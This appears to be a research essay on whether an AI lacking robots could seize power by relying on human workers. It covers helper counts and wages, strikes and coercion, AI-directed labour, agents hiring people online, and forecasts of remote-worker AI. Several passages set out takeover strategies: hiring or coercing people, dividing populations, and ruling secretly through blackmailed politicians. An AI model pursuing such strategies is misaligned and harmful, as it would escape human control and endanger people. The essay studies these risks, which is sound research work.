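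Damage that continues by itself after the AI has stopped might be an exception. RAND's climate scenario comes closest, because some gases go on heating the planet for centuries. The Sociable's list of what an AI would need for that scenario doesn't include operating without people, although Vermeer says that extinction requires all four abilities. RAND found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing such heating. The scenario deserves some weight, but it is too sketchy to put a date on.

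The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI much cleverer than RAND's researchers would not be limited to their three methods. This is a fair criticism of RAND's general scepticism about extinction, but it applies less to an AI at the level of a remote worker, which would have to rely on methods that people can already imagine.

### How many people keep AI running?

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls, because a plot that needs a million people is very different from one that needs 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. She thinks that once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced people becomes a serious part of the danger.

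She suggested to Lee that a thousand people with cameras and earpieces might be enough. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, though later in the conversation he was unsure whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. His reason was that physical tasks are scattered. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles, cut timber and pull cables through crawl spaces, so an AI could not gather all its workers in one place. A robot might do 99% of a job and still need a person nearby for the remaining 1%.

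Automation reduces the number of people needed per unit of output, but it also tends to raise output. Suppose 50 million people sustain today's AI systems and machines take over 99% of their work. The same output would then need 500,000 people, but if the AI industry had also grown a hundredfold, it would need 50 million again. An AI could depend on fewer people by staying small. A hidden group of 10,000 copies with a few spare chips and its own power supply would need far fewer people than the world's AI industry does, at least for the five to seven years its chips lasted.

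Lee also doubts that there would be a long period when a thousand people were both necessary and sufficient. If an AI needed only a thousand human bodies, he says, it could instead use humanoid robots that broke down every week, and constantly repair or replace them. So the small conspiracies that Cotra worries about may become possible only when robots can do nearly everything, and by then human helpers would save little time. For people to bring the takeover date forward by many years, the AI would have to be able to rely on millions of them.

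Fifty million people are about 1% of the world's working-age population. An AI that depended on them would have to keep them alive, along with the people who fed and supplied them, but it might not need everyone else. A disaster large enough to kill most of humanity would probably also break supply chains, so the AI would have strong reasons to avoid one. It would have less reason to avoid killing on a smaller scale.

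### Taking power and keeping the lights on

Cotra and Lee count the people who keep the AI running. The people who help it seize power are a different group, which may be much smaller. They would guard its servers, operate weapons or arrest opponents, and many of them would have to know whose orders they were following. Power-station crews and miners could keep doing their existing jobs for the same employers, so the AI would not have to recruit them, but it would have to avoid giving them a reason to stop.

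Nobody in this debate has published a good estimate of the first group. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and after which the country surrendered. The example supports the claim that takeover requires far less killing than extinction. But the death toll leaves out the German army on Dutch soil, which could occupy the towns and which other armies drove out within five years. An AI without robots would have to find people to carry out an occupation.

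Assuming each helper earns $50,000 a year gives a rough idea of what each number of helpers would cost. That wage is high for most countries but low for a chip engineer.

| People on the payroll | Wages per year at $50,000 each | Share of the world's working-age people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 million | 1 in 5 million |
| 10,000 | $500 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 100,000 | $5 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
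| 1 million | $50 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million | $500 billion | 1 in 500 |

A successful company could pay 1,000 people without attracting attention, and a very large one could pay 100,000. Employing 10 million people would cost about half of what the world now spends each year on AI infrastructure. AI systems could raise that much only by earning money on a huge scale or by controlling a government's budget. If each copy of a remote-worker AI earned $50,000 a year after computing costs, employing 10 million people would take 10 million copies. The copies would also need control of the money, which by default belongs to the companies that run them.

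The largest totals probably overstate the cost of keeping AI running. Customers already pay the wages of power workers and chip engineers when they buy electricity and computing, and they would keep doing so if the AI systems did useful work. Wages could underestimate the cost of the people who seize power, because they would need equipment and might want much more than $50,000 to take part in a crime.

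### Could people refuse?

The main objection to a takeover that relies on human labour is that the workers could stop it. They could strike, damage equipment or revolt, and an AI without robots could not replace them with machines. dnhkng argues that force would backfire in chip factories in particular, since experts who are forced to work can sabotage production or withhold what they know.

Labour has been an important source of power for ordinary people, and some researchers expect people to lose influence as machines replace them. Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, quotes a paper which argues that this could happen without AI systems coordinating to seize power, because machines would compete with people in almost every role. If AI took over before robots could replace human workers, people would still have much of this bargaining power, so the takeover would be less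 likely to last than a later one.

Workers' bargaining power depends on their job. A strike in the chip factories might not affect existing AI systems for years, because their chips would keep working. A strike at the power stations would affect AI systems immediately, but it would be hard to sustain because it would also cut off homes and hospitals. An AI that needs only one working-age person in a hundred can easily replace workers without special skills. Experts are hard to replace, but there are fewer of them, so the AI or its human enforcers could watch, threaten or bribe them more easily.

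Coercion can work even on experts. Around 1940 the Soviet Union made imprisoned engineers, including Andrei Tupolev, design military aircraft, and the aircraft flew. This counts against dnhkng's claim that nobody can extract tacit knowledge from people who aren't cooperating. But the engineers' guards and their commanders were people. An AI would need a similar chain of people who feared or trusted one another enough to keep obeying.

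An AI could also divide people. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to act against another, as has happened in many genocides. AI Impacts is more sceptical about an AI that needs the whole supply chain, because such an AI would have to win over or subdue skilled people in many countries, which seems much harder than persuading a small group it chooses. The two positions are compatible, because division is less useful against workers an AI needs in every country at once than against opponents it can do without.

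People also have to be able to survive their own strike. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population in which some people stay independent of AI. They have fewer children in normal times, but only they reproduce when the AI systems fail. In a simple version of this model, the population grows fastest when the share of independent people equals the failure rate divided by the proportion by which independence reduces a person's offspring. If failures strike one generation in a hundred and independence reduces offspring by 20%, that share is 5%. The paper warns that natural selection may favour too little independence for people to keep control of AI. A society whose food deliveries and payments ran on AI would be in a similar position, since switching the AI off would hurt the strikers first.

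People have this bargaining power only while AI depends on them, and estimates of how long that will last differ widely. While dnhkng estimates 10 to 20 years, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories, according to a summary of his interview with Luisa Rodriguez. People would presumably have to do much of the converting, so they would have a last chance to refuse. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, proposes that governments consider banning robots that can do the physical work only people can do now, partly to make sure that computers still need people.

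People also couldn't refuse to work for an AI unless they knew it was in charge. If the AI ruled through politicians it advised or blackmailed, the crew of a power station might keep the station running for years, believing they still worked for the same government.

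## How well can people stand in for robots under AI direction?

Unlike general-purpose robots, people need sleep and can't be mass-produced. But billions of people already exist, and most of them can climb a ladder or change a fuse without special training. They could bring the takeover date forward without matching robots, as long as they get enough of the physical work done under an AI's instructions.

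The evidence is indirect. Most of it is about willing workers in ordinary jobs, so it helps in estimating how much people would get done but is of little use in predicting whether they would agree to do the work.

### Ten times the output from human hands

Davidson and Hadshar expect a period of AI-directed labour before the robots arrive. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI could follow their work and advise them in real time. The AI could also use the recordings to redesign how a factory runs. It could keep track of many people on one complicated project and adjust the plan when something went wrong. Davidson and Hadshar guess that all this could raise physical output about tenfold.

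| Where the gain comes from | Estimated increase | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | studies of how much workers in similar jobs differ |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | studies of how much firms differ |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | a guess, with no source |
| Everything together | about 10 times | the product is 12, which they round down |

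For individual workers, Davidson and Hadshar use a study of mostly manual jobs in which one standard deviation of performance equals about 20% of average output. If performance follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, produces 1.6 times as much as the average worker. A similar study gives 1.9 times. They round up because AI might push people beyond today's best workers.

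The estimate for organisations draws on three papers about productivity differences between firms. Moving a firm up by two standard deviations would multiply its productivity by between 1.7 and 3.7. The estimate stops there because some firms are more productive thanks to better equipment, which AI could not improve quickly without advanced robots.

So multiplying the two gains that have data behind them gives a factor of about 3 to 7. Even that range assumes that AI direction could close the whole gap between an average worker and an exceptional one. The studies measured how much workers differ, and none of those workers were directed by an AI. Part of the gap probably comes from knowing a better way to do the job, which an AI could explain. Some of the rest must come from strength, dexterity and years of practice, which advice can't supply. Some of the difference between firms may likewise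 come from things that better management wouldn't change.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect the gain to happen only once, because people can work only so efficiently. Robots that build robots could keep doubling in number. But a single gain might be enough for a takeover. If each helper did three times as much, an AI could manage with a third as many, at least where the work is in one place. The gain would be smaller for the scattered jobs that worry Timothy B. Lee, because someone mining in Chile can't also repair power lines in Taiwan, however productive they are.

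### Would physical work hold up everything else?

AI that can do remote work would make office work abundant while physical work stayed scarce. Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, modelled how this would affect the American economy. He first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the tasks in a US government job database that a person could do entirely from home with a computer. It labelled 34% of the tasks this way, and Barnett checked a small random sample by hand.

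Economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, but they were considering a pandemic, when customers and employers accept worse service. In Barnett's data, workers could do all five of their most important tasks remotely in only about 13% of occupations. A remote-worker AI could therefore do some of the work in many jobs but all of it in relatively few.

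The 34% figure also casts doubt on Davidson and Hadshar's guess that the number of manual workers could double as people move into manual work once AI has taken over cognitive work. If everyone doing remote work in the United States switched to in-person work, the in-person workforce would grow by about half, from 66% of the total to 100%. This check is rough because some cognitive work, such as teaching a class, also happens in person. But the United States has more office work than most countries, so a doubling looks high for the world as a whole unless many people without jobs start working.

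How much the economy would gain depends on how easily remote work can replace in-person work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the scarce kind of work becomes a bottleneck. Barnett compares this to farming, which mechanisation made so productive that it is now only 1–2% of the US economy. If σ is above 1, the abundant kind of work takes a growing share of the economy, as textiles did in Britain after powered looms arrived.

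Let *D* be the amount of remote work and *H* the amount of in-person work, both measured so that today's level is 1. Barnett's formula for output, *Q*, is then

*Q* = (0.34 *D*ʳ + 0.66 *H*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

His pessimistic case sets σ at 0.5, a value that economists often use for food and other goods, which replace each other badly because a starving person can't eat a refrigerator. That makes *r* equal to −1, and the formula becomes

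*Q* = 1 ÷ (0.34/*D* + 0.66/*H*).

As AI increases *D*, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so output can never exceed *H*/0.66. If the amount of in-person work stays the same, the ceiling is 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times today's output, however many AI workers there are. Barnett assumes that half of the people AI displaces from remote work take up in-person work. This raises *H* by about 26% and the ceiling to about 1.9 times today's output, so he says output could still double.

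In his optimistic case, σ is 10 and output grows more than tenfold once remote work reaches 100 to 1,000 times today's level. That much remote work would require tens of billions of digital workers, far more than the 300 million in Holden Karnofsky's scenario. The table applies the formula to a hundredfold increase in remote work, assuming half of the displaced workers move to in-person jobs.

| Elasticity (σ) | Where the value comes from | Output compared with today |
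|---|---|---|
| 0 | remote work cannot replace any in-person work | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | food and other goods | 1.9 times |
| 1 | the point above which in-person work stops being a bottleneck | 5.6 times |
| 4 | skilled and unskilled labour | 26 times |
| 10 | Barnett's optimistic case | 31 times |

Almost all of the disagreement is about whether σ is above or below 1. Barnett thinks it is well above 1, and his main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020 about a third of American workers switched to remote work, and US output fell by about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Millions of people stopped working in the same months, and Barnett thinks their absence could explain most of the fall. If so, moving everyone else's work online barely reduced output, which suggests to him that remote work is a good replacement for in-person work. Fitting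 his formula to the data gives a σ of 12.9, which he advises readers to take with "a huge grain of salt".

Barnett mentions two weaknesses. Official statistics may have missed a fall in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video. And the people who went home may already have had jobs that could be done remotely, but did them in an office. If so, Barnett replies, more of the economy is open to AI than his 34% suggests, so the gain from automating remote work would still be very large.

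Barnett's evidence from the pandemic is reasonable for forecasting economic growth, but it doesn't help much with the question of physical work. Nurses, farmers and power-station crews kept going to work in 2020. The pandemic showed that an economy can send its office staff home for a while if physical workers carry on, but not that it could manage with fewer physical workers. Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Most fall between 1 and 3, and the true value is perhaps nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. But the split between skilled and unskilled labour is different from the split between remote and physical work, since skilled workers include electricians and surgeons, who can't do their work from a laptop.

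An average for the whole economy is a poor guide to takeover, which depends on particular jobs. Clever planning can save a delivery company many journeys, but it can't replace guards at a server hall, so σ for guarding is close to zero. The more a plan relies on jobs like this, the closer an AI is to the top rows of the table, where extra copies of itself add very little.

In those rows, raising output further means getting more out of each physical worker. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited remote work, output is proportional to *H*, so AI direction that doubled what each one achieved would raise the ceiling from 1.9 to 3.8 times today's output. Multiplying again by Davidson and Hadshar's threefold gain from better-run organisations would count some of the benefit twice, because planning and management are largely remote work, which is already unlimited in the model.

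### Novices with a chatbot in a laboratory

Davidson and Hadshar assume that an AI can talk an ordinary person through unfamiliar physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five biology tasks that require technical knowledge and careful handwork. A random half could use the internet but no AI, while the other half could also use chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

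The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Other results favored the AI group, which had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In one of those four, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of them. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even reduced novices' chance of success, but it probably didn't make them three times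 as likely to succeed.

The trial was less informative than its designers had hoped because the work was harder than they expected. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. With so few finishing in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The study also tested chatbots that are now more than a year old. GPT-5 came out while it was running, so participants had it for only about the last two weeks. Current models are much more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst AI could do.

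Some difficulties had less to do with the models' knowledge. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to hold the equipment. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a chatbot. Those who used the chatbots more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Novices may not know which questions to ask or notice when an answer is wrong, and the chatbots often answered some technical questions incorrectly.

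Davidson and Hadshar have in mind an AI that watches through a camera and speaks up unprompted, which would avoid several of these problems. In the trial, the person was in charge and the chatbot answered questions, so the result is better evidence about AI advising people than about AI directing them. But Hong and colleagues also made the job easier than it would be outside a study by giving everyone a fully equipped laboratory, so nobody had to find premises or buy materials.

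An AI with money could instead hire experienced technicians, who have the practical skill that the participants lacked. The trial matters most for a small secret plot that can't recruit specialists, or that avoids them because they would understand what they were making and would probably ask questions. Such a plot would have to rely on beginners, who would probably fail. The trial is hardly relevant to running power stations and mines, where trained crews already do the work.

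### AI agents that hire people

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. Since February 2026, they have been able to hire people through a website called RentAHuman. People list their skills, location and price. An agent can search the list, post a task and pay when it has proof the work is done. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes an early task in which an AI called Symbient offered $100 for someone to stand in a busy place with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it. The article suggests the site is probably a gimmick.

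Many people signed up anyway. Shortly after the launch, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 workers and around 80 active AI agents, according to The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. Soon afterwards, Wilkins reported in *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* that the site claimed 377,000 users and over 11,000 "bounties", its name for paid tasks. Many of the bounties were posts by people looking for work themselves. By July, sign-ups had passed 776,000, according to the platform's figures in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The site has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page doesn't list the number of completed tasks.

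Independent counts suggest that the site has few listings. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the public listings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 workers, and found 303. The home page showed 12,049 bounties at the time, exactly the total number of positions in those listings. A single listing could ask for 500 people to do the same small social media task. Wilkins's 11,000 bounties were probably positions as well.

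Of the 303 listings, 37 were marked "completed", but 35 of those had no position filled. The paper is inconsistent about how many positions people filled in total, but its breakdown implies 295, or about 2% of those on offer. Workers had sent in more than 50,000 applications. One of the researchers applied for a small job, did it and submitted proof, but was never accepted or paid. WIRED's Reece Rogers also earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's summary, *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted him at $5 an hour, so he applied for jobs himself. When he hesitated over delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, the agent offering the job sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

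The market still looked thin at the end of May. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings and kept the 779 that advertised a task. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of those. Only 72 came from accounts labelled as an agent or bot, which used just 20 names. Two rival sites had one listing between them. YeckehZaare could see what requesters asked for but not whether anybody did the work, so the number of completed tasks is still unknown.

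It isn't clear how much of the hiring AI does. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the February listings came through connections meant for software, but a person can use those too. The site labelled nearly all posters as human, including every one that used a software connection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, warns that researchers need to repeat these early measurements on other platforms and at other times before drawing general conclusions.

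Workers on the site cannot reliably tell whether their employer is a person or a program, which is probably the most useful finding for an AI that wanted human helpers. Hundreds of thousands of people registered anyway, but filling in a free profile is a much smaller commitment than turning up for work, so the actual workforce is smaller than the list of 787,000 names. In early 2026, worthwhile jobs and employers who answered applicants were scarce, but either shortage could ease quickly if AI agents became more competent and had more money to spend.

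An agent that hires a stranger also has to ask for evidence. In YeckehZaare's sample of listings, 37% of the tasks required a photograph, 27% a video and 31% some proof of the worker's identity. Robots would mostly avoid this problem, because a robot can send its controller a recording of everything it does. Checking a person's work is easy when the job is to hold up a sign, but harder when a photograph can't show whether the work was good, as with a weld or a repair inside a machine. In those cases, an AI might need a second person to inspect the work.

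An AI could find these people without a special website. It could email a building firm or a courier company, as a human office manager does, and leave the firm to supply the crew, tools and supervisor. Most physical work already goes through employers like these, so the near-empty listings on one new website are weak evidence of how much human labour an AI could buy.

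## When will AI match a competent remote worker?

An AI that hires a building firm by email must then spend months checking drawings, paying invoices, settling arguments between contractors and keeping track of what everyone agreed. A competent office manager can do all this from a laptop, so an AI that matches a competent remote worker could too. AI has been able to write the email for years, so the date of this milestone depends on when it can do the rest of the job.

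Much of the evidence for rapid progress comes from programming, where a computer can often check an answer in seconds. Few other remote jobs allow such quick checks, and a project may run for months before anyone knows whether it has gone well. New employees learn how their company works on the job, while a language model does most of its learning before deployment and then relies largely on notes. Remote workers also have to deal with people misunderstanding instructions, changing their minds and sometimes lying. Employers expect experienced employees to get routine work right nearly every time without supervision.

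Forecasters include different amounts of this in their definitions, which is one reason why their dates run from 2028 to 2050.

### Tasks that take a person a day

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, measures how long a task an AI can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. Each AI attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, at which it succeeds four times in five, is much shorter.

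Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had horizons of about 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. In three months the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. METR says the two usually follow similar trends, and the measurements are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

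The gap between the two horizons gives an idea of how much an employer could leave to an AI. METR's curve has the form

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, *h* is about 720 minutes and *p* is 0.8 at 70 minutes, which makes *k* about 0.6. The same curve then gives 90% success on tasks of about 18 minutes, and 99% success only on tasks of about 20 seconds. The last number is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. But a 12-hour horizon is clearly a long way from an AI that an employer could leave alone for 12 hours.

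An employer who knew an AI's weaknesses could do better than the curve suggests. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was a little over two hours, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an AI's failures are this predictable, a manager can give it the tasks it is good at and give the rest to somebody else.

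METR warns that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its suite has too few long tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once an AI can do nearly everything in the suite, it fails too few tasks to show where its limit is, and a handful of tasks can change the estimate greatly. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval of about 5 to 61 hours. METR added the warning when it added Mythos Preview on 8 May, and by early October its page listed no newer model. The time horizon has therefore become least informative just as AI reaches tasks of the length that matters for remote work.

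An AI with an eight-hour time horizon could not necessarily do an employee's daily work, even if the measurement were reliable. METR likens its tasks to work that a new hire or contractor could do without knowing the company. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

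### Would a client accept the work?

The Remote Labor Index scores finished work by a customer's standards. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from professionals on the freelance site Upwork, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 29 hours and $633.

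An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The AI's score, called its automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

The top score on the index has doubled roughly every three months. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index launched in late 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff*, by the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026), reports that in November Anthropic announced 41.3% for its successor, Fable 5.2, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The doubling can't continue for long, because a score of 41% can double only once more.

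The newest score comes from the company that sells the model, so it needs independent confirmation, especially of the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to reduce its human evaluators' work. The judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people, and gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 more than double its human score. Judging properly requires opening a design in professional software and inspecting it, which AI agents still do badly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was crude and untextured.

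Some of the rise also comes from better working conditions. In the July tests, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The agents at launch had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150. The models alone therefore did not improve as fast as the scores, but the gains are still real because an AI trying to earn money could give itself the same help.

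The length of a project is a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. On the index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects take freelancers longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's main finding in software, that longer tasks are harder for AI, therefore doesn't carry over to remote work in general, and neither do forecasts that extend METR's trend to all jobs.

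The index also leaves out most of what an AI would need to run a workforce. Its developers excluded projects that involve dealing directly with clients or whose results take a long time to judge, which leaves mostly design, media and technical work. An excellent manager could fail nearly all of these projects, because they don't test management skills such as telling whether a supplier is lying. An AI could therefore pass nearly all of them without having those skills.

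### How much supervision does AI still need?

AI does better on some office work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the best model scores 75.5% on tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take professionals several hours. Mercor, which built the test, recruits experts to help train AI. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) review this test, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark. They expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

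In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, even though two of them top its index of AI capabilities. Researchers may be harder to replace than most office staff, and one employer is a small sample. Still, this is the most direct evidence on whether an AI could take over somebody's job in late 2026, and it suggests that models do much better on benchmarks than at real work.

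Small error rates add up over long tasks. The analyst firm Signal65 found that a model which completes 98.6% of single office jobs finishes only about 90% of five-step workflows in IT support and similar work. Across five kinds of office role, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 failed 7 workflows in 100, half as many as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 98.6% success rate, a company that gave an AI 10,000 single jobs a month would need somebody to catch about 140 mistakes. If nobody caught any mistakes, an AI with the same success rate at each step would complete a 100-step plan without an error only about 24% of the time.

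Copies of an AI can check one another's work, as the agent and critic did on the Remote Labor Index. In the largest recent example, about 1,000 AI agents converted the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can verify. This took 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). So AI agents can now divide up and finish a very large project, but a computer could check every step of this one, which made it easy to find errors and start again. Errors are harder to find in work such as hiring contractors, because no program can check whether a contractor will turn up.

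### What the forecasters predict

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, existed. The panel's definition of AGI is close to remote-worker AI but stricter. AGI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also has to be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

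An Automated Coder, as the AI Futures Project defines it, only has to replace an AI company's software engineers. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) gives a median of mid-2028 for its arrival, and his colleague Eli Lifland expects it in mid-2030. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, from early 2026, takes the growth of time horizons as a sign that AGI is about three years away.

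| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | replace an AI company's software engineers | April 2026 | mid-2028 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person 8 hours | April–May 2026 | 2028 |
| *METR time horizons now 10x/year* | reach AGI | early 2026 | about 2029 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | succeed on 80% of software tasks that take a person 8 hours | April–May 2026 | 2030 |
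| Lifland | replace an AI company's software engineers | April 2026 | mid-2030 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | outperform top professionals in every non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's AGI dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks is 80% likely. On that condition, the experts give a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition and gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the experts' overall median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to separate questions may come from different people.

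The forecasting site Metaculus also has a well-known question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, the system must be able to assemble a detailed model car when given suitable robotic hardware. The answer is therefore partly a forecast about robots, so it can't be used as a forecast of when AI will match remote workers.

### Why are the dates decades apart?

The forecasters disagree surprisingly little about software. The experts on the panel expect AI to do eight-hour programming tasks fairly reliably by 2030, and Lifland expects AI to replace software engineers that year. Lifland's milestone is harder, but the software forecasts aren't decades apart. The experts then expect AGI to take another 20 years.

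Their definition explains some of those years. If AI has to beat professionals in every occupation, the date depends on whichever occupation is hardest for it. An AI that outperformed people in all office jobs except psychotherapy would not count, and neither would one that its developer kept for internal use. The term "AGI" also causes confusion. About six months after the panel put AGI in the middle of the century, the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", according to Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mollick and the panel could agree about everything Fable 5.2 can do and still differ on what counts as AGI.

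Forecasters also disagree about how well benchmark scores reflect AI's ability to do jobs. The top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41% in about a year, so someone who trusts that benchmark might expect AI to do most freelance projects in 2027. Someone who gives more weight to Epoch AI's trial with real work would see several missing abilities, and might expect each to take years. The trend in benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because the benchmarks don't test the disputed abilities.

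The biggest disagreement is probably over whether AI will speed up its own development. Kokotajlo's forecast depends on this more than it first appears. He expects an 80% time horizon of one year to be enough for an Automated Coder. A working year is about 2,000 hours, roughly 650 times Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours, so reaching it would take a little over nine doublings. Kokotajlo thinks the horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, the doublings would take just over three years, until around the middle of 2029. His median is a year earlier, so he appears to expect them to come faster. The exact target matters less, since returning to his previous requirement of a three-year horizon would add only about six months.

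If AI that can program well also makes AI research much faster, developers might supply the missing abilities within a year or two. There is some evidence of such a speedup. *Anthropic шокираше*, a November 2026 article on the Macedonian news site Denar.mk, reports that METR found Anthropic's internal models roughly double the pace of the company's AI progress, although many uncertainties remain. If all relevant progress went twice as fast from 2030, and the panel's experts had not allowed for this, their 20-year gap would shrink to 10 years and AGI would arrive around 2040. The acceleration would have to be several times larger for AGI to arrive in the early 2030s.

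AI might not match a remote worker equally well at every task. An AI can run thousands of programming experiments overnight, but it can't find out overnight whether a six-month project succeeded or whether a customer stayed loyal. Data on that kind of work arrives slowly, and much of it belongs to companies that don't share it. But people become good managers without seeing thousands of six-month projects. An AI that learned as efficiently would not need so much data, though nobody knows how soon developers will build one.

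### How have earlier forecasts fared?

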